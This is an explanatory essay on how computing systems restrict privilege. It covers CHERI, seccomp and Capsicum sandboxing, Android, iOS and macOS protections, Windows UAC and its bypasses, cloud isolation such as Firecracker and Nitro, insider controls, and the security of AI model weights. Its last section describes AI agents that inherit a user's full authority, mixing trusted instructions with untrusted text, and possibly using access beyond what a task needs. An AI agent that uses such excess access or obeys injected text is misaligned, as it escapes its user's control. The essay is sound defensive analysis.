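- Memory allocators, which hand out blocks of memory to the rest of a program, can need changes to as much as 10% of their code, according to *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023).
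- The Linux kernel had needed 115,253 new lines across 4,133 files by April 2025, as Shaw (2025), in *CHERI Linux*, reported, and the work was still under way.

Line counts also leave out the work around the code changes. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes defence teams who lacked tools for analysing their code and found that libraries they relied on were missing. Some had to reorganise their software. Others first moved it to Linux to check that it worked, then to CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD for CHERI.

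Most speed measurements come from Morello, a research processor that Arm built with CHERI. Python benchmarks ran 1.4 to 2.0 times slower than in an ordinary build, even after researchers had fixed several performance problems. One reason is that CHERI pointers are 128 bits instead of 64. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found in tests on Morello that the larger size halved the number of pointers that fit in the processor's fast cache, but found no notable slowdown when copying data.

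A purpose-built chip might be faster than Morello. CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* explains that Arm had to build Morello on a tight schedule by adding CHERI to an existing processor, and didn't widen the processor's memory connections to suit the larger pointers. The Alliance promotes CHERI, but the explanation is plausible. It also means that Morello can't show how fast a commercial CHERI processor would be.

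Few commercial chips exist on which to test how much code must change. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found mostly evaluations, prototypes and early pilots, and named limited chip production among the main barriers. The British company SCI Semiconductor is developing ICENI, a family of small processors for embedded devices. It raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the chips as under development.

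### Memory safety and compartments

These porting figures are for memory safety alone, which doesn't reduce a program's privileges. A version of passwd recompiled for CHERI would still run as root. An attacker would have fewer ways to take it over, but CHERI wouldn't stop a mistake in the program's logic. For instance, it wouldn't have prevented Tymshare's compiler from overwriting the billing file, because the compiler used its memory correctly but opened the wrong file.

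CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, each with pointers only to the memory it needs. A browser could put its image decoder in one compartment and its saved passwords in another, without running them as separate processes. Developers would still have to choose the boundaries and decide what each compartment may pass to the others.

In the desktop study, Watson, Laurie and Richardson only sketched compartments on a whiteboard. They judged that CHERI would probably have mitigated 91% of the past flaws they reviewed in the X11 display system, but only 43% of those in the KDE desktop. Their review considered compartments as well as memory safety, so recompiling alone may not achieve those rates. They wrote that dividing programs into compartments would require better operating system support and better developer tools.

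### Finding out what a program needs

Tcpdump needed only two new lines to enter Capsicum's capability mode, but they broke its name lookups. To find the names of the computers whose traffic it displays, tcpdump uses a system library that reads a configuration file. The library doesn't open the file until the first lookup, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode, so the kernel blocked it from opening the file. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate service.

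OpenBSD handles common cases like this in the system itself. Its "dns" promise covers what the library needs to look up names, and any pledged program may read the time zone files. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* reproduces kernel code in which a developer notes that programs often load the time zone late. Such exceptions save many developers from discovering the same problem, but somebody has to maintain them as the libraries change.

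Dividing a program can also change its behaviour without causing an error. The sandboxed gzip at first seemed faster than the original because Watson and colleagues had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the new process, so it compressed files at the wrong level. The compiler couldn't detect the mistake because each process had its own valid setting.

Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven developers with seccomp experience try to restrict a 115-line program in an hour. The program checked whether a server was responding, recorded the result in a log and renamed the log when it grew too large. Six developers got a filter working, adding between 19 and 298 lines, though the longest solution included about 200 lines of ready-made code. Their filters all differed, and allowed between 9 and 27 system calls.

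Most of the developers began by running the program under a tool that lists its system calls. The list missed the call for renaming the log, because the log hadn't yet grown large enough to be renamed. One developer gave the list to ChatGPT, and the resulting filter stopped the program when it tried to rename the log. Two developers forgot to allow the call that ends the program, which it used only after an error. The list also included calls that the program needed only while starting up. Two developers allowed all of these, including the one for starting other programs, which an attacker would find very useful.

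Seven people are too few to show how common each mistake is. Still, they were experienced, and the program was tiny compared with a browser or a mail server. Better logs can help developers correct their rules. In *Landlock news #5*, Salaün (2025) asked them to do this by testing their programs on Linux 6.15, which logs what Landlock blocks, but these logs don't show which permissions are unnecessary.

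Only one developer in the trial restricted the arguments of system calls as well as the calls themselves. Another decided against limiting the type of network address, because the filter would break if the server later moved to a newer type, and he would have to find and update the filter too.

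## Who holds root on phones and personal computers?

On a desktop, a program usually runs with all of its user's authority unless its developers or an administrator restrict it. Phone makers restricted every app from the start, including those whose developers had given no thought to security. Android and iOS both still have a root account (user 0), but the owner of an unmodified phone can't log in to it.

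### A user number for every app

Android runs on the Linux kernel but gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel's ordinary permission checks keep a game out of the mail app's files, just as they keep one person out of another's files on a shared computer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, this separation works for apps written in any programming language because the kernel enforces it.

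To use the camera or read Alice's contacts, an app has to go through an Android service, which checks whether the app has permission. Before Android 6.0, Alice had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or not install it. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (2017) explains that, since version 6.0, apps can request permissions while running, and she can refuse each one separately.

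User numbers left some gaps. For example, a careless developer could make an app's files readable by every other app. Android therefore added a compulsory SELinux policy, which, as *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) notes, applies even to root. The restrictions grew over several versions:

- In Android 5.0, SELinux separated apps from the system, but all third-party apps shared one domain.
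- Android 8.0 put a seccomp filter on every app.
- Android 9 gave each ordinary app its own SELinux sandbox, and apps could no longer open their files to everyone.
- Android 10 hid most of the shared storage from direct access.

The Android 9 rule applied only to apps whose developers had declared them ready for that version, so older apps kept working. Google's Play store now requires new apps and updates to target a recent version, which gradually reduces the number of exempt apps. The phone's maker supplies the SELinux policy, and the owner can't switch it off the way many administrators have on servers.

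*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes the principle behind these controls, which is that the user, the app's developer and the platform must all consent to an action. Even Alice can't open an app's private files unless its developer has provided a way. The paper defines rooting as changing the system so that it can start processes outside the sandbox, and treats this as a violation of Android's specification.

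### Entitlements on the iPhone

Most third-party apps on an iPhone share one user number, and a sandbox keeps them apart. An app gets additional powers through entitlements, which are labels inside its signed code. One entitlement lets an app request health data. Adding an entitlement to a finished app breaks its signature, and the phone then won't run the app.

Apple also uses entitlements for its own system services, many of which would otherwise have to run as root. Entitlements resemble Linux capabilities attached to a program file, but Apple can create one for a single service, and a process doesn't gain any by becoming user 0.

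The two companies use signatures differently. Android developers may sign apps with certificates they made themselves, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), so a signature shows who published an app but not that anybody has checked it. Apple issues its developers' certificates, and until 2024 it let them distribute iPhone apps to the general public only through its own store. EU law then forced Apple to allow other stores in the EU, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they offer.

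### Why phones could start again

Apple opened its app store in 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale the same year. Neither system had many old programs written to run with administrator privileges. Developers had to write new apps for small touchscreens anyway, so they could write them for the sandbox from the start.

Apple's control of the only store helped, because Apple could reject apps that broke its rules. But a single store wasn't essential, since Android has always allowed apps from elsewhere. Google instead controls the Android name, and a manufacturer has to pass compatibility tests that cover the security model to use it.

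Microsoft tried something similar on personal computers in 2012 with Windows RT, which ran Microsoft's own desktop programs but otherwise only apps from its store. Existing Windows programs did not work on it. In 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge for unsold Surface RT tablets. High prices and a shortage of apps also hurt sales, so the restrictions don't fully explain the failure, but it was a discouraging result for anyone hoping to sell a PC that couldn't run older programs.

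### System Integrity Protection on the Mac

Apple made a smaller change to the Mac. Since 2015, System Integrity Protection has stopped even root from changing most system files, attaching a debugger to Apple's protected programs, or loading kernel code without an approved signature. Apple's updater can still replace system files because it has an entitlement to do so. In 2020 Apple also moved the system files to a read-only volume with a cryptographic seal, so the Mac can detect changes to them.

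Root on a Mac can still add users, change the firewall and install ordinary software. The restrictions broke some utilities that put files in protected directories or altered Apple's programs, but most Mac software kept working.

The owner can turn the protection off after restarting the Mac in a special recovery mode, which an attacker who has gained root over the network can't easily do. The key that the CTSS staff proposed in 1965 had a similar purpose.

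The exceptions for Apple's own software can be a weakness. In 2021 Microsoft's researchers found that an Apple installation service had an entitlement to bypass the protection, and that programs started by the service inherited this ability. Until Apple fixed the flaw, an attacker with root could use the service to change protected files.

### User Account Control on Windows

Microsoft had more old software to support. It introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in 2007 to let people remain administrators while most of their programs ran without administrative power. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two tokens, one with ordinary privileges and one with full privileges. Programs normally get the ordinary token. If a program needs full privileges, Windows asks for approval on a protected display that other programs can't imitate.

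Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of core Windows development, reported in *User Account Control* that people saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions during Vista's first months. The prompts came from 775,312 different programs. By August 2008 the number of programs had fallen to 168,149, and with Vista's first service pack the share of sessions with a prompt was 33%. Part of the drop in that share probably came from people installing less software as their machines got older. But developers had also changed many programs that had never really needed an administrator's powers, so the prompts did some good even though they annoyed people.

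Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. In Windows 7, Microsoft stopped prompting people by default when they changed Windows settings, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Selected Microsoft programs could then get the full token without a prompt, and attackers found ways to misuse them. Both tokens also belonged to the same account and shared its files and settings, so a restricted program could change a setting that a privileged program later relied on.

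Microsoft had by then stopped treating UAC as a security boundary, so fixing bypasses was no longer a priority. In January 2026 Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, cited a public collection of 81 bypass techniques, some of which still worked on the latest version of Windows.

### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's newer design, Administrator Protection, uses a hidden second account with its own files and settings. When Alice approves a request, Windows creates a full token for that account, gives it to the requesting program, and destroys it when the program ends. With a few exceptions, Windows also no longer approves its own programs silently. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), a member of Microsoft's security staff, reported that the design at least partly blocked 78 of the 79 known UAC bypasses the team had tested.

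The separate account causes trouble for existing software. According to Microsoft, a program running with full privileges saves documents in the hidden account's folders by default, and doesn't use the fonts and colours Alice chose when she ran it normally. Even a small change to UAC can break software. Tom's Hardware reported that a security fix in August 2025 made some programs crash and caused administrator prompts to appear for people who weren't administrators.

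Microsoft's plans for the feature have become less ambitious:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Microsoft announces "a new security boundary" and hopes to turn it on by default "very soon" |
| Before release | A Project Zero researcher, invited by Microsoft to look at the design, finds nine ways to bypass it |
| October 2025 | Microsoft releases the feature in an optional update |
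| December 2025 | Microsoft disables it because of a compatibility problem |
| August 2026 | Microsoft begins releasing it again, off by default |

Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses. But its release note *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) states that Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary". The note doesn't explain the change, and it is now unclear how urgently Microsoft will fix future bypasses. In January, Project Zero's researcher had judged that Administrator Protection would improve on UAC if Microsoft turned it on by default.

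He also thought Microsoft could have been bolder. An approved program still gets an administrator's full powers, and he would have preferred something closer to sudo or Linux capabilities. He suspected that compatibility was the obstacle.

### Do people read the prompts?

All these systems sometimes rely on the user to decide whether a program should have more power. Fathi reported that in a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. People who used their own computers as administrators approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the first service pack. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit.

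Approval rates are hard to interpret because most requests come from programs that people have chosen to run, so even a careful person might approve nine out of ten. The lab result is better evidence that people didn't understand the prompts. When Microsoft tested new designs that gave more information, 83% of participants could explain them. But these were in-house tests, and people in a lab may pay more attention than people trying to get their work done.

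Research found similar problems with the permission lists that Android used to show before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

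Android's later requests, which appear while an app is running, give people more context. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their decisions soon after they made them. Participants granted 84% of requests. Refusals ranged from 10% for the microphone to 23% for the calendar, and often depended on whether people thought the app should need the permission. So people distinguish between requests when they can see what each one is for, though their expectations of what an app needs may be wrong.

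Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend replacing permission prompts with pickers where possible. If Alice wants to share one friend's number, she chooses it from a list that Android displays, and the app gets only that contact. As with passing an object capability, her choice both identifies the contact and grants access to it, so she doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt.

### Does root matter on a personal machine?

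Critics often object that desktop security protects the wrong things. In Randall Munroe's cartoon *Authorization* (2013), someone who steals his laptop while he is logged in can read his email and take his money, but can't install drivers without his permission. Likewise, ransomware can read and encrypt all of Alice's mail and documents without becoming root, and she can't reinstall her family photographs as she could the operating system.

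This seems right about a traditional single-user desktop. Root still helps an attacker hide, disable security software or survive a clean-up, but the attacker can reach much of what Alice cares about without root.

Isolation between apps answers the objection fairly well on a phone. A malicious game can't read the files of the user's mail app, and ransomware can reach only the shared files it has permission to access. Isolation also makes root more valuable to an attacker, because root combined with a way around SELinux would give access to every app's files at once.

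But isolation doesn't help if the attacker takes over the mail app, or if Alice gives a malicious app access to her contacts. An app with access can also pass data to one without it, since Android deliberately lets apps communicate. Android's accessibility services are a particular problem. They let an app read the screen and press buttons for people who can't easily use a phone, and Mayrhofer and colleagues note that other apps have abused them.

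Desktop makers have added some of this isolation. Macs now ask Alice before a program opens her Documents folder, and can keep even a root process out of her mail unless she has allowed it. Apple requires a sandbox only for apps from its Mac store. Windows has had isolated store apps since 2012, but many familiar programs still run outside that sandbox with access to most of the user's files.

### Who should have the final say?

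On a phone, as on Google's Fuchsia displays, root's power has largely moved to the company that signs the system updates. Each stage of startup checks the signature of the next, so a thief or a malicious app can't easily install an altered system. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

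Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, defended shared root access long before smartphones. His project's version of su didn't restrict its use to members of the wheel group, and he wrote in its manual that he was "on the side of the masses, not that of the rulers". He explained that a few users at MIT's AI laboratory had tried to seize control of a shared computer in 1984 by changing the operator password and keeping it secret, and that he stopped them by patching the kernel. On a system with su, a sympathetic person who learned the root password could give it to everyone else, but a wheel group would stop non-members from using it.

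His argument is less convincing for a shared machine, where root also exposes other people's files. It applies better to a phone with one owner, where the "ruler" is the manufacturer. Owners also want root for practical reasons, such as removing preinstalled apps, making complete backups or keeping a phone in use after its maker stops updating it. A single authority is also a target for government pressure. In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps, which can be used to get around censorship, from its Chinese store to comply with Chinese rules. Owners of iPhones there had no other official store.

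The security case against giving owners control is that other people can exploit it. A scammer may persuade an owner to grant root to a malicious app, or an abusive partner may install spyware while the phone is unlocked. Banks and other app developers also rely on the sandbox to protect their data.

Manufacturers have settled this in different ways:

| Device | How the owner can remove the main restrictions |
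|---|---|
| Google Pixel phone | Unlock the startup software, which erases the phone's data |
| iPhone | No official method |
| Mac | Turn off System Integrity Protection in recovery mode |
| Windows PC | Usually unnecessary, because the owner is an administrator |

Erasing the phone when its bootloader is unlocked is a sensible compromise, because a thief or partner who unlocks it doesn't get the data already there. Unlocking can still inconvenience the owner, because apps can check whether the phone is running approved software, and some banking apps won't work if it isn't.

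iPhone owners who want root have to jailbreak the phone, which means using a security flaw to get past Apple's restrictions. They then have to avoid updates that fix the flaw, which leaves them exposed to attackers who know about it. A US copyright exemption has allowed people to jailbreak phones since 2010, but it doesn't require Apple to help them.

The dispute has also reached apps that don't need root. Mayrhofer and colleagues listed open access among Android's basic rules and wrote that central vetting of developers was not required. In August 2025 Google announced that, starting in four countries in September 2026, certified Android devices would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity with Google. Google said this would make it harder for malware distributors to return under new names. F-Droid, a store for free software, replied that the rule would end its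 project. In November 2025 Google promised experienced users a way to install unverified apps, with warnings meant to stop scammers from talking people through it.

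## Can a data centre run without anyone holding root over it?

Root has power over only one machine, and in a data centre that machine is often virtual. Suppose Alice rents a server from a cloud company and logs in as root. She has all the usual powers over the server, but it is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with other customers' servers. A program underneath it, the hypervisor, controls which memory, disks and network connections her kernel can use. Even as root, Alice can't read another customer's memory, because her kernel can't reach it.

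The cloud company can therefore give root to thousands of strangers. It still has to stop them from breaking out, and to decide which of its own employees get root on the layer underneath, where one person might be able to read every customer's data.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

Containers separate customers with the least overhead, but they all make system calls to the same host kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let one customer reach the others. The company can block more of the calls, but then some programs stop working. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) noted in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

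Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between a program and the host's kernel. It intercepts the program's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, an unprivileged process that does most of a Linux kernel's work. A seccomp filter limits the Sentry to a small set of calls to the host's kernel, and the Sentry has to get files through another process, the Gofer. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to get past these limits.

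*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor can't run as many programs as Docker, because the Sentry's imitation of the kernel doesn't support every system call. Containers under gVisor may also share the host's copies of files, which *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) treats as a possible source of leaks between customers.

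Amazon built Firecracker for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand. Firecracker gives each workload a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. One server might hold 8,000 of these virtual machines, so it would have been impractical if each took seconds to start and used a lot of memory. Firecracker starts one in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead per machine.

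Firecracker's developers achieved this mainly by leaving out features. A hypervisor on Linux usually combines KVM, the part of the kernel that uses the processor's support for virtual machines, with a program called QEMU that imitates the rest of the computer. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker replaces it with about 50,000 lines of Rust, but doesn't support USB, sound or video and can't start Windows.

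| | Containers | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers share | The host's kernel, which they call directly | The host's kernel, which only gVisor calls | The host's kernel, behind a virtual machine |
| What has to work correctly | The kernel code that containers can reach, out of about 20 million lines | The Sentry, the Gofer and the kernel code they use | Firecracker, 120,000 lines of KVM and the other kernel code they use |
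| Speed | Close to running without isolation | Slower system calls, memory allocation and networking | Little loss in computation, some in memory and networking |

The speed entries combine several tests. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) summarises one study that found gVisor significantly slower than Docker, and another that found that Firecracker outperformed gVisor in networking, memory allocation and file access. van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, found containers the fastest overall.

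They also found, to their surprise, that gVisor and similar systems made more calls to the host than containers did. By their measure, this gave those systems a larger attack surface, so any security advantage had to come from the extra layers. But they measured ordinary test programs. A hostile program in a container can try every call its filter permits, so the measure probably overstates how safe containers are.

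Firecracker is small, but the host underneath it still runs Linux, so flaws in the host's kernel, such as Januscape, still matter. Agache and colleagues accepted this larger trusted computing base partly so that Amazon's engineers could use the Linux tools they already knew.

### The administrator's position

These barriers protect customers from one another but not from whoever administers the host. Access lists do little to stop someone whose job requires the access. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of classified documents in 2013 and gave many of them to journalists. He had worked as a system administrator, and administrators could move files between systems without attracting much attention because doing so was part of their job.

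That summer the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%, largely through automation. The Defense Department's inspector general later found, in a report that became public in 2017, that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

A two-person rule, an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, works only if the second person understands the request and is willing to refuse it. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, as many Windows users did with administrator prompts.

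### Zero Touch Prod

Google combined approval with automation in a programme called Zero Touch Prod, which covers accidents as well as malicious staff. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives examples of such accidents. An engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the name and shuts down one that is serving users. Another writes a quick script to delete old data from a few servers, but a misplaced wildcard applies it to every server.

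The risk grows with the number of people who have direct access. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed 14 engineers per service, enough to keep someone on call, which makes 1,400 engineers for 100 services. If each engineer had a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), the chance of at least one outage would be under 1.4% for a single team but over 75% for all 1,400.

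Under Zero Touch Prod, automation makes a change, or software checks it beforehand, or an engineer uses an emergency route that leaves a record. For work that still needs a person, Google put a program called a proxy between the engineer and the service. The proxy holds the access that the engineer used to have, much as sudo does on a single machine. A sensitive request goes through these steps:

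1. The engineer sends the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy asks an approval service for a second person's consent and waits.
3. The approval service notifies colleagues who are allowed to approve, and one of them reviews the request.
4. The proxy carries out the request and records who made it, when and why.

The proxy also limits how fast anyone can read or change user data, so an engineer can't copy all of it at once. A separate check can block an engineer from stopping a service that is still receiving users' traffic. Google also wanted to run only programs built from code that a second engineer had reviewed, but that alone would not have been enough, because an engineer could still switch a service off or restore an old version with a known flaw.

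Czapiński and Wolafka classified a sample of Google's reports on past outages and extrapolated from it, estimating that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages within its scope. They said the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, but published neither amount. The estimate depends on hindsight and comes from people who were promoting the programme. It covers only outages, so it doesn't measure how well the system protects against an engineer who wants to steal data.

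### Emergency access

Engineers call an emergency route "break-glass" access, after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Google needed several, because the proxies and the approval service could themselves fail:

| What has failed | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| The approval service | Call the people who run it, or ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert the security team |
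| Something the proxy depends on | Ask for the proxy's emergency mode, which might keep its logs locally |
| The proxy itself | Ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access |

The last row describes a return to the old arrangement. Google could make direct access rarer and more visible, but somebody still had the power to grant it.

An emergency route tends to become the new root because it can't depend on the usual checks, which may have failed, and has to permit almost anything, since nobody knows what will break next. If ordinary approval takes an hour, an engineer with a deadline may also decide that her problem is an emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka evidently expected some misuse, since they suggested that teams track how often people used emergency procedures without an emergency, but they published no counts.

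In a conference talk on the same problem, Brett Beekley said that even routine work often requires changes nobody had predicted. His team responded by ranking the methods engineers can use, and engineers must choose the highest one that will do the job. The methods at the top give them little or no direct access.

Temporary privileges reduce the danger in another way. An engineer might get root on one machine for an hour to fix a fault, then lose it automatically. A thief who steals her password at any other time gains much less. But during that hour she has all of root's power, and she could create an account or alter a program, leaving changes that remain after her access ends.

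Companies can also make emergency access too difficult. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. Facebook had a tool to block such commands, but a bug kept it from working. The engineers' usual remote access depended on the failed network, so the company had to send people to the buildings, where locks and tamper-resistant hardware slowed them down.

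### AWS Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs its customers' servers on machines that have no emergency access. AWS states that nobody can log in to a host in its Nitro System or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Operators doing maintenance can send only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Separate cards handle disks and networking, a security chip protects the firmware, and the hypervisor has no command line.

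Each operator needs a short-lived digital token that covers particular commands on particular machines. Quotas limit how many machines one person's commands can affect. AWS says that separate teams run its access controls and its monitoring to keep misuse from going undetected.

Without root access, engineers can't examine a fault on the machine where it occurs. AWS acknowledges that in rare cases it has to work with a customer to reproduce a subtle problem on separate debugging hardware, which can be less convenient. It doesn't say how often this happens or how long it takes. AWS can probably tolerate this more easily than most organisations because it has many interchangeable machines and already has to cope with hardware failures.

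AWS commissioned a review from the security firm NCC Group. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's promises and no way to switch on a login in exceptional cases. But they relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no practical testing and did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware or the cards. Their review is good evidence that AWS designed the system without an operator login, but weaker evidence that the machines work as designed.

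AWS has since tried to prove part of the hypervisor correct. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. The work resembles the seL4 proofs, and Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) put it at 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof. So far the proof covers the main operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. AWS offers the component only on Graviton5 servers and plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

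As on phones, power over these machines has moved mainly to whoever releases their software. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* requires several people to review and approve every change, and AWS installs changes in stages. One dishonest engineer should therefore find it hard to add a back door, but a group of reviewers or the company itself could do so more easily.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

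Apple tried to limit its own power as well as its employees' in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the company argues that even well-designed emergency access is exceptionally hard to limit while someone is using it. For instance, an administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data.

Apple's servers therefore have no remote command line, debugging tools or general log, even during an outage. Staff receive only the measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for them.

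Apple could still sign software that recorded every request. To make that hard to do secretly, it lets a user's phone check what a server is running:

1. Apple adds a digital fingerprint of each software release to a public log. It can't remove an entry without detection.
2. The server provides cryptographic proof of which software it is running.
3. The phone compares this with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

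Researchers can examine the software behind each fingerprint, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish it, so a bad release could handle requests for some time before outsiders could find the problem.

Apple doesn't say how much harder repairs have become. If a fault doesn't appear in the chosen measurements, engineers presumably have to reproduce it elsewhere or release new software that measures something else. Restarting a server also destroys the keys to its stored data, so some evidence about a fault may be lost.

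Outsiders can check more of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) than of Nitro. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits considered it far better than many existing designs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers researchers up to $1 million for a flaw that lets them run their own code on the servers with full privileges. PCC still depends on Apple's hardware, which is harder for outsiders to inspect than the software.

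In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA chips. The ban on privileged access applies there too, and Apple keeps control of the software. But Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so some were not yet in place at the time of the announcement.

### Protecting AI model weights from insiders

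For an AI company, the most valuable files in a data centre may be a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Someone with root on a machine running the model can usually read the weights from memory, even if the stored copy is encrypted.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, a US research institute, is the usual framework for this risk. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop organised criminals and many insiders, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND urged developers to start by letting fewer people access the weights, setting up insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders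 to simulate attacks.

Most employees who work with a model need to run it but don't need to copy its files. A proxy like Google's could send them the model's answers without giving them access to the weights. Researchers who modify the weights are harder to restrict because they need more direct access.

Later work has concentrated on level 5 security, which nobody has built yet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme that would cover personnel as well as hardware, software and buildings. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write requirements for a data centre that could meet level 5 and still let developers work productively.

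In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to the methods developers use to improve their models. People can learn some of these methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so restricting root protects them much less than it protects model weights.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place. Access to the model's weights required two people's authorisation, employees' computers would run only approved programs, and limits on outgoing data were meant to make the weights slow to steal. But Anthropic's standard for this level of security did not cover "sophisticated insiders", the people in the position most like Snowden's, who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could ask for it.

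The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see sensitive projects and blocked outgoing internet connections unless someone approved them. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, which doesn't show that the company had reached them. In February 2026 Anthropic published further goals, including keeping central records of its most important development work and using AI to search them for signs of misuse by insiders.

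These descriptions came from the companies or from press reports, and outsiders have had much less to check than with Apple's servers. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that the developers' actual security levels aren't public. The speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. The data centre's controls would not protect a copy on a laptop.

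Cloud companies can already reduce the number of people who hold root over a machine. Wilson presented Nitro as a way to run a model without exposing its weights to AWS's operators. The developer's own administrators still have root inside the virtual machine. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests building a machine image that shuts them out too, so a developer could serve a finished model from machines that nobody can log in to.

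Training a model this way would be harder. Apple's servers all run published software that changes only with a new release, but researchers training a model change their code constantly and have to find out why a run failed. A developer could require approval for each change and allow only selected measurements to leave the cluster, but every unexpected failure would then give the researchers a reason to ask for emergency access.

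## What privileges do AI agents run with, and can they be narrowed?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a program called the agent runtime carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The agent therefore has the runtime's privileges.

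If Alice starts the runtime from her own account, the kernel gives it her user number, as it does for any program she runs. The agent can then read her diary, log in to other machines with her SSH keys, and act on websites where her browser is still logged in. It can also become root if sudo lets her do so without a password. Her spelling checker has the same ambient authority but its code never uses most of it, whereas an agent may use any of it, depending on the model's output.

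Connecting an agent to online accounts gives it further privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories. With one common kind of access token, the agent can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open bug reports in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

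Some agents need broad access to be useful. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines, works across their files, mail, calendars and other accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, one of them designed mainly for security. All four gave the model trusted instructions and untrusted text mixed together. They also enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so a flaw in that code could defeat the restrictions. OpenSSH's developers had separated the handling of input from the enforcement of restrictions more than twenty years earlier.

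### Why programs are easier to restrict

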